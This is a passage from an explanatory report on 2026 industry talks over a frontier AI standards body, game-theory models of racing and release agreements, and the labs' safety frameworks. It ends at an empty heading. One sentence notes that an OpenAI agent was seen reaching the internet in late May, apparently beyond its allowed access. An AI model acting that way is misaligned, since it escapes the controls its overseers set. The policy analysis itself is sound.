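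Summaries of that one report give two explanations for why the order stalled, which could both be true. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, and adds that her outlet had not independently verified the report.

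The accounts also differ on who might run SAFA. 金融界 reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists Krishnan as one of several candidates, along with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and cautions that the companies had not formally approached some of them. Small contradictions like this are unsurprising because the accounts all rely on the same few anonymous sources.

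### What rivals can do behind closed doors

A private conversation lets a lab head find out what others would accept without committing to anything. Had Hassabis published first and then heard that the administration hated the idea, Google would have been associated with a failed proposal, and rivals would have had little reason to support it. By talking first, he could drop whatever nobody would accept. The drawback is that outsiders never learn what he dropped, which may have included the parts that would have improved safety most.

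Labs can also use a private channel to share findings that are too sensitive to publish. For example, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Other companies were training similar agents, and an early warning might have led them to check their own systems. A public warning at that stage could have shown attackers where to look. But OpenAI itself missed the sign, so it had no warning to pass on. The press accounts of the 2026 talks concern a standards body, so it is unknown whether the labs exchanged such findings.

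Rivals can also make concessions more easily in private. In June, Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, saw the main split between the three chiefs in how much power each would give the federal government. By September, Anthropic was working on a body that would have no government oversight, at least at first. Amodei did not have to publicly announce a retreat, and he had not really retreated, since his essay that month still called for government regulation. Anthropic could work on the body that was achievable while still pushing for regulation.

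The last use is to bring officials a joint position. Officials who receive three plans from three competitors can reasonably suspect that each plan favours the company that wrote it. A single plan removes some of that suspicion and saves the government from choosing between companies. In September the White House reportedly sent a message that in effect asked for such a plan. The request was also a convenient way to put off a decision shortly before an election, and nothing in the reports shows that the White House committed to act once the companies agree.

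### Where private talks fail

The worst weakness is that outsiders cannot tell whether rivals have really agreed or are only being polite. In July Hassabis said that rivals agreed "at a high level". Most people in the industry would accept independent testing at a high level, but they disagree over which tests to run, who runs them and what happens to a model that fails. The public has no minutes or drafts that would show how much progress the three companies have made on these questions. A person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. According to 李's summary, this person warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies mainly to ease public concern.

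Private talks also leave people out. On September 13 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere competes with the three companies and so has an interest in saying this, but the complaint is fair because rules written by three large labs will tend to suit large labs, even if all of them mean well.

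Leaving people out can also be a tactical mistake. A small group reaches agreement faster, but it has to defend the result against everyone it didn't consult. Neither Meta nor Nvidia belongs to the group of three, and if 李's account is right, their heads helped stall the executive order by publicly opposing new rules. Hassabis may have sounded out Zuckerberg and Huang too, but no account of the talks mentions it.

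Competitors who meet privately to discuss when to release products also take a legal risk, because competition law can treat such talks as collusion. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Even if he is right, an innocent meeting looks more suspicious when people learn it was kept secret.

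Finally, anyone can abandon a private understanding and deny that it existed. Bessent is a mild example. In July, unnamed sources said he was helping to design a standards body under federal oversight. In early October, he said publicly that the labs must own their risks and that alarmism without solutions is not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The two positions are compatible, because an industry body is one way for labs to own their risks. But if Bessent did change his mind over the summer, Hassabis had no published promise to hold him to.

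### The two ways side by side

| | Speaking out in public | Persuading in private |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Staff, recruits, customers, journalists and legislators, who then press rivals | A handful of lab heads and officials |
| Cost to the speaker | Accusations of hype or self-interest, and lost time if the company acts and nobody follows | Low at first. Later, the risk that a rival exploits what it has learned, or that a leak looks like collusion |
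| What binds | Reputation, because anyone can quote the promise | Trust and the prospect of dealing with the same people again, until someone signs a text |
| How failure shows | Rivals visibly carry on as before, or the speaker visibly breaks a promise | Often it doesn't. Meetings stop or a launch date slips, and nobody has to explain |

A company that makes a public promise gives something up that day, which is why rivals take the promise seriously. In private talks, companies give up little until near the end, when each has to accept a text that limits it. The talks of 2026 had not clearly reached that point by the end of September, when the three companies were still discussing what SAFA would do and who would lead it.

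### How much credit either way deserves

No company used only public or only private persuasion. Hassabis published a long proposal and gave interviews about it. Anthropic, the most public of the labs, spent two and a half weeks in June negotiating with the government over its frozen models, and it was already in the three-company talks before Amodei's September essay. Constantin noted that all three chiefs published a plan for regulation within five weeks of one another that summer.

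If The Information's sources are right about the order of events, Amodei's September essay did not start the talks on a standards body. His June essay could have helped to start them, and so could the government's treatment of Anthropic that month. OpenAI admitted to the talks three days after the September essay. The essay may have affected that timing, but the story had already leaked by then, and the leak explains the timing just as well.

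OpenAI credited Hassabis, and specifically the idea he had published. Its statement is better evidence of his importance than of which of his two methods, public or private, worked. A company working with its two main competitors has good reason to trace the project to a public document, because doing so makes the work look less like a secret deal.

The companies probably got from three plans to one mostly through private talks. By mid-July the three chiefs had published separate designs that disagreed about the government's role. Two months later their companies were working on a common design, which required negotiation, and none of that happened in public. It is much harder to tell how much Hassabis contributed, because he changed jobs partway through and no published account describes a meeting at which he changed a rival's mind.

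The effort has so far fallen short of his own standard. He wanted a body that answered to the US government and was running before the end of 2026. The companies were planning one without government oversight, and their target had slipped to the end of the year or early 2027. Months of talks with senior officials, apparently including the Treasury secretary, persuaded one part of a divided administration, but that was not enough to get the executive order signed. Zuckerberg and Huang's open opposition may have had more influence than all the quiet support, which would make it the year's clearest success for public advocacy, in this case for fewer rules.

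Outsiders will be better able to judge the private talks if SAFA publishes its terms. They could then compare those terms with the three plans from the summer to see which company made concessions, and on what.

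## Why a company would keep or break an agreement

Even if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sign the same standard, each could break it. The temptation will be greatest when a company has a finished model and a rival close behind. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how strong that temptation is and what would reduce it.

### Two companies, one release

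Suppose two companies have each finished a new model. Each can hold its model back for full safety tests or ship it at once, without knowing what the other will do. The figures that follow are illustrative. If both companies make the same choice, each earns 10 in sales. If only one ships at once, customers switch to it, so it earns 14 and the other earns 6.

The chance that an untested model causes a serious incident is 15% if one company ships one and 20% if both do. If an incident happens, each company loses L, even one that tested its model, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry. If L is 20, a company that is the only one to ship untested expects 14 − 0.15 × 20 = 11. The table gives each company's expected result for three values of L.

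| | L = 20 | L = 40 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It ships, the rival holds | 11 | 8 | −1 |
| It holds, the rival ships | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| Both ship | 6 | 2 | −10 |

At L = 20, a company does better by shipping, whether its rival ships or holds. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival holds, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival ships. Both therefore ship and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a bare promise to hold doesn't solve it because each company still gains 1 by breaking its promise if the other keeps it.

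At L = 40, a company does better to hold if its rival holds (10 against 8) and to ship if its rival ships (2 against 0). A company that breaks an agreement therefore does so because it is afraid its rival will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If a company thinks its rival will hold with probability p, it expects 10p from holding and 8p + 2(1 − p) from shipping, so it should hold if p is at least one half.

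With these sales figures and risks, the prisoner's dilemma ends when L passes about 27. Once L passes 80, holding is best whatever the rival does, so at L = 100 the companies don't need an agreement.

People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore just disagree about the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Companies can also disagree about the danger. If one thinks L is 40 but knows its rival thinks L is 20, it should expect the rival to ship, so it should ship too. One sceptical company can ruin an agreement that all the others wanted to keep.

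### What trust, verification and penalties each repair

Suppose the agreement includes a penalty F for shipping early, and inspectors catch a violation with probability d. A company that ships early can expect to lose d × F. At L = 20, shipping while the rival holds now earns 11 − d × F, so holding becomes stable once d × F exceeds 1, because neither company can then gain by being the only one to ship. Any penalty above 2 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is everything a company earns from the release when both hold.

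Companies still need some trust in each other if the penalty is small. With d × F at 2, a company that expects its rival to ship gets 4 from shipping and 3 from holding. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company again holds only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hold. Holding is best whatever the rival does only when d × F exceeds 3.

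Trust alone can therefore solve the problem at L = 40 but not at L = 20, where a company that is certain of its rival's honesty still earns more by cheating. Penalties remove the gain from cheating only if someone is likely to notice it. Verification makes penalties effective and gives each company a reason to trust the other. Without penalties, verification does not deter cheating on a single release at L = 20, because a company that is caught loses nothing.

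Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the general problem while all three worked at OpenAI. They listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- confidence that others will cooperate
- a large gain for everyone if all cooperate
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain from exploiting a cautious rival
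- a large loss for everyone if nobody cooperates

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a company stands to gain more from cooperating, its rivals have more reason to expect that it will. Askell and colleagues admit that describing the decision as a choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple. Companies can invest in safety to different degrees and may fall short without meaning to. They may also be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word, so they could punish an honest mistake or let real cheating pass.

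### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out the company's best-known conditional commitment. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and there were a reliable way to verify it. It argued that a pause by one lab would mostly just change which company was in front.

Hassabis and Amodei had said much the same at Davos in January, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant it, their companies are in something like the game at L = 40. Felstead (2026) similarly explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*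 that no lab heeded the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

But a company in the prisoner's dilemma has good reason to make the same promise. At L = 20, a company that intends to ship earns 11 if its rival believes the promise and holds, and 6 if the rival ships too. The promise alone is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do. Anthropic's later decisions to bring in outside evaluators and delay a training run are better evidence, because they would hurt a company that planned to cheat.

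Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for another to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart, and find that each would rather stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. Anthropic's promise has this weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not specify any of these. Its condition also covers developers in several countries, so a single refusal could release Anthropic from the promise.

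OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The rival doesn't have to give anything up in return, but the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide that no rival qualifies.

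### More competitors

An agreement among five companies is harder to sustain than one between two, if only because each company has more rivals to worry about. Suppose a company believes that each rival will keep the agreement with probability 0.8, independently of the others. That is well above the threshold of one half when there is only one rival, but with four rivals the chance that all of them keep it is only about 0.41.

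*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar conclusion using an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much each team minds losing. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

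If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much they care about losing, and μ is the range of possible capabilities. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five produce one 80% of the time. If the two teams care half as much about losing, the risk falls to zero. These results depend on harsh assumptions, which are that there is one prize, each team chooses once, and nobody can respond to a rival's choice.

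*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and extra competitors push the whole industry towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

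This reasoning shows a weakness in the two-company game, where holding is always best at L = 100 only because a second untested release raises the chance of an incident from 15% to 20%. If the chance stayed at 15%, a company whose rival had shipped would always do better by shipping too, however terrible the incident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rational developers deploy AI even though this leaves society worse off. The region grows as the losses from a catastrophe increase. A company that fears an incident will be more careful only if it believes its own care will reduce the risk.

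Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the effect of competition. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It suffers only part of the harm that its speed may cause, while arriving early improves its own chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan follows the labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field:

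| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is not a forecast. The comparisons between rows are more useful. Most of the improvement comes from removing the prize for speed, which suggests that an agreement should punish cheating and also try to reduce what a company gains by being first.

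Gan also considers requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The risk among three racing labs falls from 75% to about 54%, but part of the benefit disappears because the labs also spend more on capabilities. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House accord to slow the race, since it includes safety audits but no limit on speed. A release standard could have the same problem if it required more tests but left companies free to speed up everything else.

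The models differ on what one careful company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what they already have to lose. Even when they slow down, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule covering all companies.

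### A clear leader

A company that is far ahead loses less by testing for longer. Suppose customers mostly wait for the leader, so it earns 9 instead of 6 when it holds and its rival ships. At L = 40 it now expects 3 from holding and 2 from shipping, so it holds even if it doesn't trust its rival. A rival that understands this does best by holding too.

Armstrong and colleagues get the same result when every team knows where the others stand. In their model, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead makes the winner reckless. US frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, which this model suggests is dangerous.

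*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can either race to superintelligence or accept a moratorium on it, and argues that self-interest could lead them to accept the moratorium. Much should depend on how badly the loser of a safe race does, because neither country has much reason to risk racing if coming second is nearly as good as winning.

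Companies that are behind may be harder to keep in an agreement. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the risk of a setback, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more players. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. The data did not support the researchers' prediction about how different levels of risk would change behaviour. The results suggest that a warning about danger may do little to restrain a company that is behind, although players in an experiment may not behave like company boards.

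### Repeated releases and hidden progress

Frontier companies release new models several times a year, so a company that cheats will face the same rivals again. Suppose that at L = 20 each company holds as long as the other has always held, and ships every time after a violation. A company that cheats gains 1 on the current release and loses 4 on every later one. It has no net gain from cheating if each release matters to it at least one fifth as much as the one before. If rivals need one more release to notice, the company gains on two releases before losing anything, and the required fraction rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

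These conditions are fairly easy to meet, which is a good reason for optimism about agreements between companies that expect to compete for years. But the conditions fail if one release could put a company permanently ahead, because that company would no longer need to fear how its rivals respond in later rounds. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make an agreement both more necessary and harder to keep.

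*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The results resemble those for the three values of L. When the danger is low, the firms can only race. In a middle range, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, racing no matter what is no longer a stable outcome.

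The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast a rival's progress lowers that profit. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so firms can sustain a slower pace at lower levels of danger. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so trust matters over a wider range when rivals do each other more commercial harm.

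Fudenberg and Koh then assume that firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing fails if models stay hidden for too long. An embedded evaluator could shorten that time.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. With two teams and the figures used earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know one another's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can cut corners but can't threaten to respond later. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can make that threat, so being watched deters them from cutting corners. Sharing information is therefore probably safer as part of an agreement with consequences for breaking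 it than as a substitute for one.

Even within an agreement, faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust either can happen, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, a problem that very fast detection removes.

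### What the companies actually stand to gain and lose

In the game, a company that ships alone earns 14 and its rival earns 6. The real gap depends on how many customers switch during a delay and stay away afterwards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the labs, whatever their stated missions, are private companies with a reason to take market share from one another. But Askell and colleagues warn that being first is not always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's mistakes. A few weeks of testing probably cost a company far less than a year's pause, so an agreement on release tests should be easier to keep than an agreement to pause.

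Listing on the stock market adds pressure to grow. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion when it called for a way to pause. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before that call, and that OpenAI was preparing its own filing. The newspaper's writer saw calling for a pause while going public as a strategy more than a contradiction, because a credible pause favours whoever gets to define it. In July, Axios put the share of the stock market tied to enthusiasm for AI at roughly 40%, so a long slowdown would also upset many investors who own no shares in a frontier lab. Still, Anthropic announced its training delay soon after going public, so a listing does not rule out small sacrifices.

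Employees can make cheating riskier, because a company that secretly broke an agreement would have to rely on the silence of people who signed the July statement on pacing. But employees who own shares also benefit when their company wins, so managers can't count on staff to always prefer caution.

Liability should raise the cost of an incident to the company that causes it, but it works best for ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safer products are often better products, but finds that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Part of the reason may be that a company can't pay more than it has, as Askell and colleagues note. If an accident did a hundred times more damage than the company was worth, its owners would lose only the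 company, and L would reflect only that loss.

The assurance game exists only because a scandal at one company can hurt the others. Suppose instead that an incident hurt only the company that caused it, and that each untested release carried its own 15% risk. A company would then gain 4 in sales by shipping and lose an expected 0.15 × L, whatever its rival did. It would ship if L were below about 27 and hold if L were above that, so trust would make no difference.

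In 2026, rivals shared at least some of the consequences of one company's problems. After restricting Anthropic's models in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 too. The attack on Hugging Face in July embarrassed OpenAI most, but its rivals also faced new calls for regulation. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

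*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that smaller disasters of this kind will not deter developers, because the winner still takes everything. OpenAI's pause in training that summer is evidence against the strongest form of that prediction, but the pause was short. Memories of an incident also fade. If a company lowers its estimate of L from 40 to 20, trust will no longer be enough, and an agreement that held without penalties in the months after a scandal will need them.

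## What a common release standard would have to contain

Inspections and penalties deter cheating only if everyone can tell what counts as cheating. A rule such as "test thoroughly before release" would not be enough, because two companies could both claim to have followed it after very different amounts of work. A standard that inspectors could apply has to settle six things:

- which models it covers
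- which dangers a company has to test for
- how testers run the tests
- what result triggers which safeguard
- who can approve or block a release
- what the company has to do afterwards, including monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Amodei's June proposal covers most of this list in outline. It would let the government block models that fail outside tests, run either by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises. Amodei also wanted prompt reports of serious incidents, and protection against officials using the power for political favouritism. His essay doesn't specify which tests to use or what result would count as failing.

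According to 李's summary of The Information's report, which relied on unnamed sources, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how labs should carry out promises they had already made. In September, the planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or what counts as a frontier model, and the reported list of functions includes no power to block a release.

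### What the companies already promise

The labs' own safety frameworks are the obvious starting point for a common standard. The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company said in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

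| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Cyberattack threshold | None | High: removes bottlenecks that limit attacks. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
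| AI research threshold | Can replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Lower level: progress substantially faster than in the past. Higher level: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Method | Tests and a written argument about the risk | Automated tests with preset scores, then judgement | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds, then expert analysis |
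| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Use inside the company | Published analysis of the riskiest internal models | Safeguards before large-scale use at High for cyberattacks, and during development at Critical | Safeguards for high-risk uses, under the research and misalignment thresholds only |
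| After release | New risk report every three to six months | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Monitoring, which can lead to a new risk assessment |

Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, also have policies. METR's undated survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found conditions for halting development in Meta's policy but not in xAI's. It also listed Meta's policy, but not xAI's, as covering when to test and how to draw out a model's full abilities. The survey checked only whether a topic appeared, which is a low bar, and companies revise these policies often.

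Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already agree on a basic structure. Each company sets capability thresholds, tests whether its models have reached them, and expects safeguards before it publicly releases a model that has. All three cover biological weapons and AI that automates AI research, and all three keep the final decision inside the company. A common standard could adopt this structure quickly, but agreeing on the thresholds would take much longer.

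### The same words for different thresholds

The word "critical" is misleading because OpenAI and Google use it differently. At OpenAI, it is the higher of two levels and means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google's "Critical Capability Level" is the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, which is closer to OpenAI's lower level, High. OpenAI released its first model treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and has released several since, so it might routinely release a model that Google would call "critical."

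The companies also measure harm differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's policy covers "catastrophic" risk, with threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A standard that used Anthropic's term could leave out disasters that OpenAI's definition includes.

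The companies set different thresholds for automated AI research. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall short of OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. Google gives no number. Anthropic also decided in July that a model would not cross its threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that steady progress may well continue without accelerating. But under this rule, a lab could hand most of its research to AI and remain below the threshold.

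Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic held back Mythos largely because of its hacking ability and Amodei wants the government to test for the same danger. Anthropic writes that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere. Its models do have cyber safeguards, but the policy contains no cyber limit that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

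Even an exact threshold doesn't settle how sure a company must be that its safeguards work. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly left this out, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it paused some training for two weeks, and later declared Astra Critical in the same post that judged the safeguards sufficient. This may well satisfy the wording, since OpenAI was free to decide what a Critical standard was. A common release standard would have to define how sure a company must be before that company had a finished model ready to release.

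### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies' frameworks include provisions about competitors. Under its provision, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

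Google considers rivals' models when it estimates how much risk its own model would add. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also recommend weaker protection for a model's weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker protection.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

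An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all rivals with such models can make that strong argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed" their overall level of protection and delay until it does. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. These clauses can therefore raise or lower standards, depending on what rivals do.

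A common standard is worth having because companies can use one another's releases to justify weaker safeguards. One careless release gives Google grounds to accept weaker safeguards, and OpenAI may then have two releases to cite. Customers add to the pressure to loosen safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A rival with looser controls would have a more convenient product to sell. A shared minimum would prevent the companies that signed it from loosening their safeguards in response to one another.

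The same clauses make the minimum hard to write. If the standard keeps them, a company that never signed can weaken it for everyone by releasing a dangerous model, and an open-weight release would weaken it permanently. Without them, companies that sign have to maintain safeguards that may no longer reduce the danger much, because attackers can use the other model. OpenAI's three conditions are the best starting point for a compromise. A standard could add that members can relax a safeguard only by a joint decision, which expires after a few months unless they renew it. Companies would also need better information about one another, since Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether its own clauses apply.

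A common standard could make it cheaper to protect model weights from theft. Anthropic recommends that companies secure the weights of the most dangerous models against the strongest plausible thieves who are not part of a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would therefore not have to guard against one another.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a model called Kestrel, which solves 92 of 100 tasks in a test of exploiting known software flaws. Experts then give it ten well-defended systems to attack, and it breaks into three without help. The model and figures are invented.

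At OpenAI, a score above a preset level triggers a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a deeper study. The expert trial makes a rating of High very likely for Kestrel. If the group decides on High, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before a public release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If the group decides on Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Whether Kestrel is Critical depends partly on whether three systems out of ten count as "many", and OpenAI gives no number.

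Google DeepMind's process would also start with a score that crosses an alert threshold. Its analysts would then estimate how much more damage attackers could do with Kestrel than they could without generative AI. If the increase is severe, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model once its governance body agrees. In the safety case, the company may take into account that a rival's equally capable model is already on sale with weaker safeguards. Google's misuse rules don't require such safeguards for internal deployment, so staff could use Kestrel in the meantime.

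Suppose both companies have signed a common standard. Any model that scores above 70 on the shared test goes to an expert trial on ten systems that the developer has not seen. If the model breaks into one to four of them, it goes in the lower tier. If it breaks into five or more, it goes in the upper tier. In both tiers, the model must refuse at least 95% of outside testers' attempts to misuse it before the public gets access. In the upper tier, the company also needs outside approval before its own staff use the model widely.

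Kestrel is in the lower tier whichever company built it. It refuses only 90% of the attempts at first, so the company retrains it for three weeks, and it then passes at 96%. Two months after release, a customer finds a trick that usually gets past the safeguards. The company has to report this within three days and switch off the affected functions until the model passes again.

The common standard makes the outcome easier to predict, but ten systems are a small sample. If a model breaks into 40% of such systems in the long run and each attempt is independent, it has a 37% chance of breaking into at least five of the ten and reaching the upper tier by luck. With 50 systems and a cut-off at 25, that chance falls to about 10%, but the trial needs far more expert time. The standard could also treat results just below a line as if they were above it. OpenAI did something like this with Astra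 on August 7, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Computing power or capability

A standard needs a way to decide which models must take the shared test that Kestrel's company had to run. Amodei proposes a threshold of computing power, which is practical because a company can estimate the amount before training begins, inspectors can check it without judging how capable the model is, and small firms stay exempt.

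But computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Its framework also covers smaller models distilled from larger ones, if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It covers existing models too, when the company changes how people can use them, for example by releasing the weights. A threshold based on computing power could miss both.

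A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but someone has to test a model to know whether it has crossed the threshold. It also shifts the argument to which tests to use. SAFA's planners want the body to set benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, according to 李, but those companies could come under the rules later if their models became capable enough.

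The two kinds of threshold work better together. The standard could require companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to run a cheap screening test, and require a full evaluation of models whose results reach a set level. It would also cover a model trained with less computing power if that model matched a covered one on common benchmarks. Similarly, under Google's framework, the company may check models that are not at the frontier for large gains in capability.

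### Fixed tests or expert judgement

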